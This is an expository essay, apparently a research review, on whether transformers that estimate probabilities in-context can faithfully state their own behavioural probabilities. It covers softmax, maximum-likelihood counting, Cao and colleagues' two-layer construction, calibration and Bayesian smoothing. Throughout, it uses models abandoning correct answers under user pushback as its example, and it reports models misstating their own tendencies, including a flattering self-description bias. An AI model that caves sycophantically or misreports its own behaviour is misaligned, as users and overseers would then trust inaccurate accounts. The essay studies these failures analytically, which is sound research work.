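# Can a transformer that estimates probabilities from its context report its own probabilities faithfully?

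## What it means for a model to report its own probabilities

A language model is a computer program that continues text. At each step it computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Because this process is random, a model's behaviors also have probabilities. For example, it might refuse a certain request nine times in ten, or abandon a correct answer one time in three when a user objects. People who rely on the model have reason to want to know these probabilities.

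The easiest way to get a model's probabilities would be to ask the model. Judging whether its answer is useful is harder than it looks, and much of the confusion comes from the word "probability", which has at least four meanings here.

### From the next word to a count of cases

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the network's last layer computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

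$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

These are the model's output probabilities, and drawing the next token from them is called sampling. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature, $T$. Suppose a single token decides whether a model concedes a point, and the concession has probability 0.35 at $T=1$. That probability falls to 0.22 at $T=0.5$ and approaches zero as $T$ does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points out that such settings operate on a next-token distribution that the network has already fixed. They still change what the model does, so we can say how often it concedes only for a given temperature.

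The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text and adjusts its weights (its internal numerical settings) to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next. Take a situation in which "yes" followed in 30 cases out of 100 and "no" in the other 70. A model that gives "yes" the probability $q$ has the loss

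$$-0.30\,\ln q \;-\; 0.70\,\ln(1-q).$$

The cross-entropy loss is 0.765 at $q=0.10$ and 0.616 at $q=0.35$, and its minimum is 0.611 at $q=0.30$, the observed frequency. The probabilities that make the observed data most likely are called the maximum likelihood estimate. For discrete data like these, that estimate is the observed frequency, which can be found by counting. Training on cross-entropy loss moves a model toward that frequency, but only weakly near the minimum, where an error of 0.05 barely raises the loss.

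Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Wagner and Abend (2025) observe in *Express Your Doubts* that reinforcement learning rewards single responses and never a distribution, so the reward alone would favour putting all the probability on the best-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying from the pretrained model, but the model's probabilities still become partly a policy about which response to give, rather than only estimates of which text comes next.

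A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Cao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks*, study a clean version of this. The prompt holds a set of complete records and one unfinished record, and the model must estimate the distribution of the next missing entry and then draw from it. The maximum likelihood estimate for the value $j$ is

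$$\hat p(j) = \frac{\text{records that match the new case and have the value } j}{\text{records that match the new case}}$$

where "match" means agreement on those earlier entries that directly influence the missing one. Imagine 100 records of users disputing a model's correct answers, with 30 surrenders among them. In 40 records the user claimed to be an expert, and the model gave in 18 times; in the other 60 it gave in 12 times. For a new user who claims expertise the estimate is 18/40, or 0.45. For one who does not it is 12/60, or 0.20. Cao and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can come as close to this count as one likes. Their result is the reason to ask about self-report in the first place: a machine that can estimate probabilities from a record might be able to do so for a record of its own behaviour.

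### Four probabilities

This example again involves disputed answers, but without the detail about expertise. A model has answered an exam question correctly, and the user replies that the answer is wrong. The model's prompt contains its record, which shows that it gave in to this kind of pushback in 30 of 100 cases. Before the next exchange, the model is asked how likely it is to give in, and it writes 0.10. Its actual probability of giving in is 0.35.

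The numbers in the example above are invented, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a real case. It measured how often models abandon correct answers under pushback in each subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Llama 3.3 70B's rate varied by subject, but the model forecast a rate of 0% for every subject.

| Quantity | What it is | In the pushback example |
|---|---|---|
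| True frequency | How often the event happens in the world | 0.30 in the record |
| Internal estimate | The probability at which the model's own computation arrives, in words or not | Unknown |
| Acting distribution | How likely the model is to produce each outcome when it acts | 0.35 give in, 0.65 hold |
| Stated distribution | The probabilities the model writes down when asked | 0.10 give in, 0.90 hold |

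*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for these quantities in medical diagnosis: the true probability that a patient with certain symptoms is ill, the model's belief about that probability, the number the model reports, and the probability that the model takes each available action. They are easy to keep apart in this setting because the patient's illness and the model's action are different events. When the question is about the model's own conduct, the event is the model's action, so the quantities become easy to confuse.

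A model's estimate of an event's probability can differ from the probabilities with which it acts. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model's internal estimate is exactly 0.7. If training rewarded correct guesses, the best policy is to guess heads every time, as Wagner and Abend explain, so the acting distribution puts probability 1 on heads. The right answer to "How likely is heads?" is then 0.7, while the right answer to "How likely are you to guess heads?" is 1. A model that answers 0.7 to both questions correctly reports the coin's probability but misreports its own probability of guessing heads.

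Of the four, only the internal estimate can't be read directly, so researchers have to infer it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fits a hidden belief to a large number of a model's responses about each case, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability recovers. The share is over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. This is encouraging about stated probabilities, but the beliefs concerned events outside the model. A model could summarise its view of a patient very well and still have no usable estimate of how it would itself behave under pressure.

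### Adding up the ways to give in

The acting distribution needs more care than the table gives it, since a model produces strings of tokens and people care about outcomes. "You're right, it's B" and "Apologies, the answer is B" are different strings and the same surrender. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $w$ a complete response, and $\phi$ a rule that assigns every response to an outcome. The probability of the outcome $y$ is

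$$A(y \mid x) = \sum_{w\,:\,\phi(w)=y} p(w \mid x), \qquad p(w \mid x) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}).$$

The probability of one response is the product of the output probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The probability of an outcome is the sum over all the responses that amount to it. In the pushback example, the model might give in with "You're right, it's B" (0.14), the apology (0.11), "Good catch, B" (0.06) or one of many rarer phrasings (0.04 together), for a total of 0.35. Someone who counted only the most likely response would report 0.14, less than half the total.

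Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. But we can estimate it by running the query many times and measuring the share of outputs that show the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the probability that a query elicits a behaviour as the expected value of this share. If the true probability is 0.35, an estimate from 400 runs will fall within about 0.05 of it 95% of the time.

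People choose the rule $\phi$, and they can disagree about it. One reader may classify "You may be right, though I'd still lean towards A" as giving in, while another classifies it as a polite refusal. Wagner and Abend raise the same problem with the string "probably heads", which matches neither outcome of a coin flip. Two people who apply different rules to identical samples will measure different acting distributions, and a model whose self-report follows a third rule may look wrong to both.

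### Faithful, honest, calibrated

A stated distribution about the model's own behaviour is *faithful* when it matches the acting distribution. The usual measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between the model's behavior and its stated probabilities is $\tfrac12(|0.35-0.10| + |0.65-0.90|) = 0.25$, and the distance between its behavior and its record is 0.05. These values depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. For example, "hold" could be split into holding firm and hedging. If the model gives in, holds firm and hedges with probabilities 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, but states 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the distance between behavior and statement rises to 0.35, because combining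 the last two outcomes hid part of the error.

If the model got its 0.35 by estimating from the record, the gap of 0.05 between record and action is an estimation error. Even then, it may not be the model's error, because a model with a steady rate of 0.35 would surrender 30 times or fewer in 100 cases about one time in six, so the record could understate the rate. The gap of 0.25 between statement and action is a failure of faithfulness. Sampling noise cannot explain it, because anyone can run the model a few thousand times and show that 0.10 is wrong.

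Neither gap proves dishonesty. An *honest* report gives the reporter's own estimate, accurate or not, so testing for honesty means comparing the stated 0.10 with the model's internal estimate, which the table marks as unknown. If that estimate was also 0.10, the model was honest but badly informed about itself, and if it was 0.35, the model was dishonest. Yamin and colleagues allow for both, and add a third possibility that fits neither very well, that fine-tuning has taught the model to put systematically distorted probabilities into words. A report can also be dishonest but faithful by luck, as when the model's internal estimate is 0.10 and it writes 0.35.

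Others draw a similar distinction. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the agent's own beliefs. They note that an agent with limited knowledge can still be honest but may not be able to be truthful. Their formal definition covers answers that name a single value, and the natural counterpart for probabilities is reporting one's own estimate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief and the model intends the listener to accept it. A discrepancy between two numbers is not enough to establish either condition.

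*Calibration* is a property of a set of reports. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events it gave probability $p$, a fraction $p$ occur. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for correctness as $\Pr(C=1 \mid S=t)=t$, where $S$ is the stated confidence and $C=1$ means that the answer was right. The same definition applies to behaviour if $C=1$ means, for example, that the model gave in, and $S$ is the model's stated probability of giving in.

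Reports can be calibrated overall and still be wrong in every case. Suppose a model gives in to pushback with probability 0.60 on law questions and 0.10 on arithmetic. Over 100 exchanges of each kind, it will give in about 70 times in 200, a rate of 0.35. If it states 0.35 before every exchange, its reports are calibrated, but each is off by 0.25, the same error as the stated 0.10 in the original example. A lawyer who reads them won't learn that the model is more likely to give in on law questions. If the model stated 0.60 for law and 0.10 for arithmetic, its reports would be both calibrated and faithful.

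Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, illustrate this with a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. They propose asking for faithfulness on each answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) already scores this as one minus the average gap between how decisive a model's sentences sound and how confident it is internally. For a forecast with two outcomes, the same formula is one minus the total variation distance, so the pushback report would score 0.75. That is only halfway between a perfect score of 1 and the baseline of 0.5 for decisiveness unrelated to confidence.

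### Being right and predicting oneself

Most research on the confidence of language models is about how likely an answer is to be correct. In self-prediction, the model instead estimates what it will do. In the pushback example, the model might answer 0.95 to "How likely is it that A is the right answer?" and 0.35 to "How likely are you to abandon A if the user objects?", and both could be accurate. We need an answer key to check the first estimate, but we can check the second just by running the model on the prompt enough times.

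In Yona and colleagues' account of faithful uncertainty, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which is a prediction about behaviour. They argue that faithful reports are feasible because they require only information inside the system, not knowledge of the outside world. But a model can repeat an answer in ten fresh conversations and drop it as soon as someone objects. Even a faithful report of confidence in an answer does not settle how the model will act in other situations, which is what people want to forecast.

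There are five main views on whether a model's ability to estimate probabilities from a context and act on them also lets it tell people, in numbers they can check, how likely it is to behave in a given way. The first is that the output probabilities are already a faithful report, since a transformer like that of Cao and colleagues samples from the numbers it displays. The second is that models can describe their own tendencies in words. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models on average predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Blandfort and Pawar hold a third view, that these descriptions are generic and reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave, plus a flattering bias. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states mixed. The fourth view emphasizes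 incentives. Proper scoring rules seem like a solution because they give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports a true estimate, but Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers in training cannot by itself guarantee an honest model. The fifth view is that developers should run the model and count how often the behavior occurs, as Jones and colleagues do, instead of asking the model.

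## The case that the output probabilities are already a faithful report

On the simplest view, nobody needs to ask a model for its probabilities, because its output probabilities already show them. If "yes" has the output probability 0.35, the model writes "yes" in 35% of runs. Unlike a forecast in words, an output probability can't be mistaken or dishonest, because it produces the behaviour it describes.

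Researchers who study what models have learned about language often treat the output probabilities as a faithful report. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading probabilities directly off the output layer with asking the model about them. For example, to find out which verb a model expects after "The keys to the cabinet", one can read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. They treated the direct reading as the ground truth, so any disagreement counted against the prompted answer. Across six models, the prompted answers differed from the direct reading, and the gap generally grew as the question became less like plain continuation. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied the same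 standard to 21 open models.

The view is most convincing for a model that estimates probabilities from its context and then samples from the estimate, because the probabilities that determine its behaviour also summarise the evidence. Cao and colleagues designed such a transformer on paper and then trained others to do the same task.

### Counting with two layers

The records in their set-up come from a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables directly influence which. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists how likely each of its values is for every combination of its parents' values. For example, four yes-or-no variables could describe an exchange in which a user disputes a correct answer: whether the user claims expertise, whether the user repeats the objection, whether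 the user says please, and whether the model gives in. If only the first two directly influence whether the model gives in, they are the parents of that variable, and its table has four lines, one for each combination of their values.

The transformer receives $N$ complete records, but not the tables. Its input is a matrix with one column for each record and a last column, $q$, for the unfinished one:

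$$X=\begin{bmatrix} x_{11} & \cdots & x_{1N} & x_{1q}\\ \vdots & & \vdots & \vdots\\ x_{M1} & \cdots & x_{MN} & x_{Mq}\\ p & \cdots & p & p_q\end{bmatrix}$$

Each $x_{mi}$ is a one-hot vector, a list of $d$ numbers with a 1 at the observed value and 0 everywhere else. Entries the transformer hasn't drawn yet are all zeros. The markers at the bottom show which variable comes next, and $p_q$ also distinguishes the unfinished record from the others.

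Call the next variable $m_0$, and let $I$ be the set of records that agree with the unfinished one on all the parents of $m_0$. The maximum likelihood estimate is then an average of one-hot vectors,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} x_{m_0 i},$$

which gives the share of matching records that have each value.

The first layer deletes everything except the next variable and its parents. It makes no use of attention. Its feed-forward part replaces each number $x$ in the matrix by

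$$x-\max(0,\;x-2k),$$

where $k$ is 1 for the next variable and its parents and 0 for all others. Since $x$ is either 0 or 1, $x-2$ is negative, so where $k=1$ the maximum is 0 and $x$ survives. Where $k=0$, the layer subtracts $x$ from itself. In the example, this wipes out whether the user said please. The list of parents for every variable sits in the weights of this layer, and the marker $p$ selects the right entry.

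The second layer counts using attention, which takes a weighted average over the columns of its input. Each record's score is a constant $c$ times the number of parents on which it agrees with the unfinished record, and a penalty keeps the unfinished record from getting much weight. Softmax turns the scores into weights. The records that agree on every parent tie for the highest score, so they share almost all the weight equally. Averaging their one-hot vectors therefore gives approximately the fraction of these records that have each value. The output step then copies the part for the next variable.

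Theorem 4.1 in Cao and colleagues states that for every Bayesian network and every $\epsilon>0$, a two-layer transformer exists whose output $f(X)$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(f(X),\hat p)\le\epsilon$$

whichever variable comes next. The weights also stay moderate. The theorem bounds each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The bound is $2\sqrt{D+1}$ for one matrix in the first layer, where $D$ is the largest number of parents of any variable, and $3\log(MdN/\epsilon)$ for the two matrices that compute the attention scores. For all the others it is 1. Making the error ten times smaller raises the logarithmic bound by only about 7.

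The proof has two gaps. It assumes that at least one record matches, because otherwise the count is zero divided by zero. It also defines the output step for only one next variable, although the theorem requires a single set of weights that works for all of them. The second gap looks repairable. An output step that sums the parts for all the variables would come close, since the parents' parts cancel almost to zero, but its norm would be $\sqrt{M}$ instead of 1.

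### Ten records

Suppose the context holds ten records, and in the new exchange the user claims expertise and repeats the objection. Four records match on both points, and in three of these the model gave in, so the estimate is 3/4, or 0.75. Let the other six agree with the new exchange on exactly one of the two parents, which makes them as hard as possible to screen out, and let one of the six be a surrender. Leaving aside the small weight on the unfinished record, the share of attention that leaks to these six is

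$$\frac{6}{4e^{c}+6}.$$

| Sharpness $c$ | Weight on the six wrong records | Output for "gives in" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.652 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.750 |

At $c=0$ every record counts equally, and the output is the overall rate of four surrenders in ten. For an error of at most 0.01, the proof uses a $c$ of about 27. This is much larger than this example needs, and it leaves the six wrong records with roughly three trillionths of the weight.

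The sampling algorithm then draws a value from the output, writes it into the last column and moves on to the next variable. It uses no other probabilities, so the model's estimate is also the distribution it acts on. Any error in the estimate changes the behaviour by the same amount. With $c=2$, for example, the output of 0.65 is a poor estimate of the 0.75 in the records, but the model also gives in 65% of the time.

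The same holds for much larger errors. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences of paired symbols and then secretly scrambled the labels. After 1,024 tokens, the transformers' log loss was still 2.31 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source, close to the theoretical prediction of 2.24 bits. Their output probabilities described the source very badly, but sampling from them would still have produced tokens in exactly the proportions they displayed.

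### What the experiments measured

Theorem 4.1 establishes only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Cao and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on records of yes-or-no variables drawn from networks of three shapes: a chain, a tree and a more general graph in which some variables have two parents. For each shape they generated 50,000 sets of random tables. Each context held 100 records, and they revealed a network's variables one at a time during training.

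The transformers were compared with two ways of counting. One uses the true graph and matches records only on the parents. The other, called naive inference, matches records on every earlier variable and soon runs out of data. With six earlier variables there are 64 possible combinations, so 100 records leave only one or two per combination, whereas matching on two parents leaves about 25. The transformers performed about as well as the count with the true graph and needed fewer records than naive inference, so they had evidently learned which variables matter. They also worked on contexts of 5 to 100 records, although they had trained only on 100.

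On the general graph, transformers trained on 200 or 400 records at a time learned the structure. Those trained on 5 or 10 did poorly on a variable whose two parents have parents of their own, and with many records in the test context they did worse than even naive inference. Depth mattered less than the length of the training contexts. A trained two-layer transformer behaved similarly to the six-layer one, though it did somewhat worse and varied more between runs.

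Cao and colleagues also used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated each state in each year as a separate context and assumed that all contexts share one graph but have different tables. After training the transformer on five years of data from 49 states, they tested it on California. Its accuracy rose as they added Californian records to the prompt, up to 600, with the weights unchanged.

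All these comparisons score accuracy, meaning how often the most probable value is the right one, which barely depends on the probabilities themselves. In the ten-record example, outputs of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.99 all lead to the prediction "gives in" and get the same score. The problem is worse in the artificial tables, where every probability lies between 0.15 and 0.30 or between 0.70 and 0.85. A transformer that identified only which side of one half each probability was on would reach the best possible accuracy with almost any outputs on that side. The cross-entropy loss does depend on the probabilities, and it fell during training, but that doesn't show how close the outputs came to the count.

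Real language models can score almost perfectly on their top answers and still have miscalibrated probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question from models that had only been pretrained. When these models reasoned step by step about school arithmetic, their most frequent answer was almost always right, yet it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

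Better evidence comes from comparing the probabilities directly. Feder and Urbanke computed the optimal predictions for their artificial sources by combining the evidence in the context with knowledge of how the sources were made. They measured how far the transformers' probabilities were from this optimum using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra loss in bits from using one distribution when the other is correct. For their largest models, the average gap was below 0.01 bits per token. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance was therefore below about 0.06. Smaller models could be much worse. After 1,024 tokens of a sequence with hidden structure, two-layer transformers still lost about 0.14 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source. The gap was 0.038 for the optimal predictor and 0.040 for eight-layer models with more training.

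Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found similar agreement in 45 tiny transformers with 4,051 parameters each, reported in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. The causal networks they used had one cause and two effects. Learning the value of the cause should shift the predicted probability of an effect by 0.60 on average, and in the trained models it shifted by 0.56. Unlike in Cao and colleagues' set-up, the tables stayed the same throughout training, so the models could store them in their weights. Together, the two studies provide evidence, which the accuracy scores could not, that trained transformers can output numerically good probabilities, at least in small artificial worlds.

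### Reading a decision out of a longer reply

In a chat, the decision may come early or late in the reply. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, extend the direct reading to such cases. They find the first token that settles which of several options the model has chosen, such as the brand name in "Based on the information provided, I would choose Huggies". They then take the probabilities of all the options at that position and rescale them to sum to one. They call the result the "model belief" for that run, without taking a position on whether models have beliefs.

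They prove that the average of these readings over many runs equals the rate at which the model chooses each option. Let $h$ be the text before the decisive token, $b_h(j)$ the reading for option $j$ after that text, and $C$ the model's choice. Given $h$, the model picks $j$ with probability $b_h(j)$, because the sampling program draws from those very numbers. Averaging over all the texts that could have come first gives

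$$\mathbb{E}_h\,[\,b_h(j)\,]=\Pr(C=j).$$

Suppose a model opens a quarter of its replies with an apology, after which it gives in with probability 0.8. It opens the rest by restating its reasoning, after which it gives in with probability 0.2. Its overall rate of giving in is $0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.2=0.35$. A reading of the probability after the opening is exact for the text before it, but it will be either 0.8 or 0.2, so a single run can badly mislead someone about the overall rate. Averaging several readings still gives a more precise estimate of that rate than averaging the same number of yes-or-no outcomes. The variance is 0.0675 for readings and 0.2275 for outcomes, so an equally precise estimate takes less than a third as many runs. In Sun and Zhang's experiment with simulated shoppers who responded to prices, using readings reduced the necessary computation by up to a factor of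 20.

This result holds only if the program samples from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, which many systems don't do. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) discusses top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. If a model's next token begins a refusal with probability 0.70, partial help with 0.26 and full compliance with a harmful request with 0.04, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the first two tokens. The chance of refusal rises to 0.73, and full compliance never happens. Someone relying on the raw 0.04 would warn of behaviour that the deployed system can't produce. Reading the probabilities after every adjustment, immediately before the draw, avoids this error.

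Not everyone can read the output probabilities directly. Hu and Levy mention that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting outside users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models. The report still exists, but users without access have to estimate it from samples.

A reading at the decisive token also comes late, because by then the model has written most of what led to the decision. To get the distribution before the reply begins, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, to predict from the question alone how the model's own answers would be distributed. Their theory is that cross-entropy training calibrates a model's answers when this distribution is easy to predict. A model that is right 60% of the time when it puts 70% on an answer could lower its loss by shifting some probability away,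 but only if it can identify such cases in advance. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, those whose answer distribution the adapter predicted well were also well calibrated. The distribution was generally easy to predict for short answers but not for long mathematical reasoning, since the model usually can't settle on an answer until it has worked through the problem. An early report of the distribution the model will answer from therefore seems feasible for some questions, though it takes extra training and a second output.

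### The behaviour and the world

Several well-known objections to output probabilities do not count against this view, because they concern how well the probabilities reflect the world or a model's beliefs. For example, Wagner and Abend, who would prefer models to state probabilities explicitly, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. The output probability of "green" is a bad estimate of the colour of bananas, but it is exactly right as a forecast of what the model will write next, which is all that a report about the model's own behaviour needs.

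*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* considers whether the probability of the token "Yes" could measure a model's confidence in a claim. It can't do so alone, since "sure" and "absolutely" also express agreement. Adding the probabilities of synonyms doesn't solve the problem, because a model may put 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. The two probabilities describe the model's behaviour without being combined, since it will write "Yes" 70% of the time and "probably" 12% of the time.

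Post-training can make a model's output probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, so the share of samples that gave an answer was a reasonable guide to whether the answer was right. A version that also went through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair, was significantly miscalibrated. Its output probabilities were still as good a guide as before to which answers it would give.

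Another of the philosophical objections does apply to output probabilities, because each reading is valid only for one exact prompt. A model can assign different probabilities to "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" To read how likely a model is to give in when a user objects, someone has to put a specific objection in the prompt and run the model up to the decision. But a person who asks a model about its tendencies usually wants to know about many situations that the prompt doesn't contain.

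### From the theorem to a self-report

Within a single prompt, then, the probabilities read from the output are the ones the transformer acts on. That is far from showing that a transformer that can estimate and sample can therefore report on itself. Theorem 4.1 shows that weights exist for a given network. A different graph needs different weights, because the first layer stores the list of parents and only the tables come from the context. Suppose the stored graph lacks the arrow from claimed expertise to surrender, and the context is the earlier log of 100 disputes, with surrender rates of 0.45 for self-described experts and 0.20 for other users. The transformer would output 0.30 for everyone.

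*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (2026) relaxes this requirement. It proves that a two-layer transformer can also infer from the context which earlier tokens matter, by averaging over the possible structures. But these structures are links between positions in a sequence. An assistant's conduct depends on its training, the wording of the request and other influences, and nobody has a complete list of them.

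It is also odd to call the counting transformer's output a report on itself. If someone replaces the ten records with forged ones in which the model always gave in, the transformer will always give in. The records determine what it does, so it has no tendency of its own that they could describe correctly or incorrectly. A chat assistant that reads a log of its past behaviour, however, already has some rate of giving in from its training, and it may act on that rate whatever the log contains.

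The theory also assumes that the records are independent of one another, which fails once a model's own actions enter its record. In the example of four matching records with three surrenders, the program might add each new exchange of the same kind to the context. The model's rate would then become 4/5 if it gave in next time or 3/5 if it held firm, and each later exchange would shift the rate again. This process is known as Pólya's urn. The share of surrenders eventually settles at a level that depends on how the early exchanges went, and here it has a one in eight chance of settling below one half. The 0.75 was exactly right for the next exchange, but it could be far off as a forecast of how often the model would give in over the following year.

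The outcomes in the theorem are also single symbols, while a concession can be spread over a paragraph without any one token deciding it. The most serious gap is that the counting transformer never makes a statement. It outputs a distribution over the values of a variable and samples one of them, but it is never asked a question and has no words to answer with.

Suppose the network has one more variable, a percentage that the model writes just before it acts, stating its chance of giving in. Suppose also that this variable has the same parents as the variable for giving in, and that the percentage was 10 in all four matching records. Theorem 4.1 applies to this network too, so it guarantees a two-layer transformer that writes "10%" almost every time and then gives in with probability 0.75, a total variation distance of 0.65 between statement and action. If all four records had contained "75%",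 the same transformer would have written that and been right. In both cases it gets the stated figure by counting earlier statements and the acting distribution by counting earlier actions, and nothing in the construction makes the two counts agree.

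## Whether trained models count cases or lean on prior expectations

Theorem 4.1 guarantees that there is a transformer that reproduces the frequencies in its context, but training may produce one that estimates probabilities differently. The difference matters most when the event in question has never happened. Suppose a model's context lists 100 episodes of a task, and the model misbehaved in none of them. The maximum likelihood estimate of its misbehaviour rate is 0/100, or zero.

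The standard alternative adds a constant $a$ to every count. If an outcome occurred $k$ times in $n$ cases and there are $d$ possible outcomes, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{k+a}{n+ad}=\frac{n}{n+ad}\cdot\frac{k}{n}+\frac{ad}{n+ad}\cdot\frac{1}{d}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the observed frequency and an even split between the outcomes, with the even split counting as $ad$ cases. With $a=1$ and two outcomes, 100 clean episodes give 1/102, or about 1%. Statisticians call this add-one or Laplace smoothing. It is a simple case of Bayesian estimation, which starts with a distribution over the possible rates (the prior) and updates it with the data to get a new distribution (the posterior). The add-one estimate is the posterior mean when the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

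Both numbers are awkward as self-reports. A report of zero means that the model will never misbehave, which 100 episodes can't establish, since a model that misbehaves in 1% of episodes still has a 37% chance of a clean record. A report of 1/102, or about 1%, is more cautious, but it isn't a measured rate. It depends heavily on the prior, and with $a=0.1$ the same record gives about 0.1%.

The standard error of a frequency, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, estimates how far the frequency typically falls from the true rate by chance:

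| Record | Frequency | Standard error | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.30 | 0.046 | 0.304 |

For 30 surrenders in 100 disputes, the two estimates differ by less than a tenth of the standard error, so it matters little which one a model uses. The standard error formula fails for the clean record because it gives an error of zero, even though the true rate could easily be 1%.

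### The prior comes from the training data

If a network is trained on many sequences of zeros and ones, each with its own rate of ones drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then on average one in 102 of the sequences that start with 100 zeros will continue with a one. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the output matches that share, so training pushes the network towards 1/102. An output of exactly zero would give an infinite loss whenever a one came next. The network is still matching a frequency, but across the training sequences rather than within its context.

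Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, describe the general result that a transformer trained on randomly drawn tasks outputs the Bayesian prediction, given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation. Its prior is the distribution of tasks in training. For example, if the context holds 5 ones in 32 and the rates of ones in the training tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal output is 6/34, or 0.176, rather than the observed frequency of 0.156.

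This makes it doubtful that the transformers trained by Cao and colleagues perform maximum likelihood estimation, despite the title of their paper. Since their artificial tables contained no probability below 0.15, the ideal predictor would estimate 0.158 after 100 clean records. It is unclear what the trained transformers would estimate, because such a run would be very rare in their training data. Even at a rate of 0.15, 100 clean records in a row occur only about once in 11 million runs. Cao and colleagues use a "learned prior" to explain how their transformers made predictions when no record matched, and why they sometimes predicted better than counting with the true graph when records were few.

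### Small networks on Markov chains

Better evidence comes from Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a new, randomly drawn chain. The ideal prediction for the probability that symbol $j$ comes next is the add-one estimate $(n_j + 1)/(n + k)$, where $n_j$ is the number of times $j has followed the current symbol, $n$ is the number of times any symbol has followed it, and $k$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

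Two-layer transformers reached a near-ideal loss in stages. They first gave all symbols equal probability, then relied on how often each symbol had occurred overall, and only after a long plateau began to use what had followed the current symbol. By the end, each symbol in the first layer attended to the one before it, and the current symbol in the second layer attended to those that had followed its earlier occurrences. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head. It counts, and the version they built by hand outputs plain frequencies, with no constant added to the counts. In a long context, plain and smoothed counts give nearly the same probabilities, so a near-ideal loss doesn't show which of them a network has learned.

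Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, compared models' output probabilities with the smoothed estimate. A two-layer transformer matched it fairly well, but a one-layer transformer failed. A single layer of Mamba matched it most closely. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back over it with attention. Bondaschi and colleagues also proved that a simplified Mamba can compute the smoothed estimate exactly. At least for small networks trained on an evenly spread prior, smoothing describes the result of training better than maximum likelihood does.

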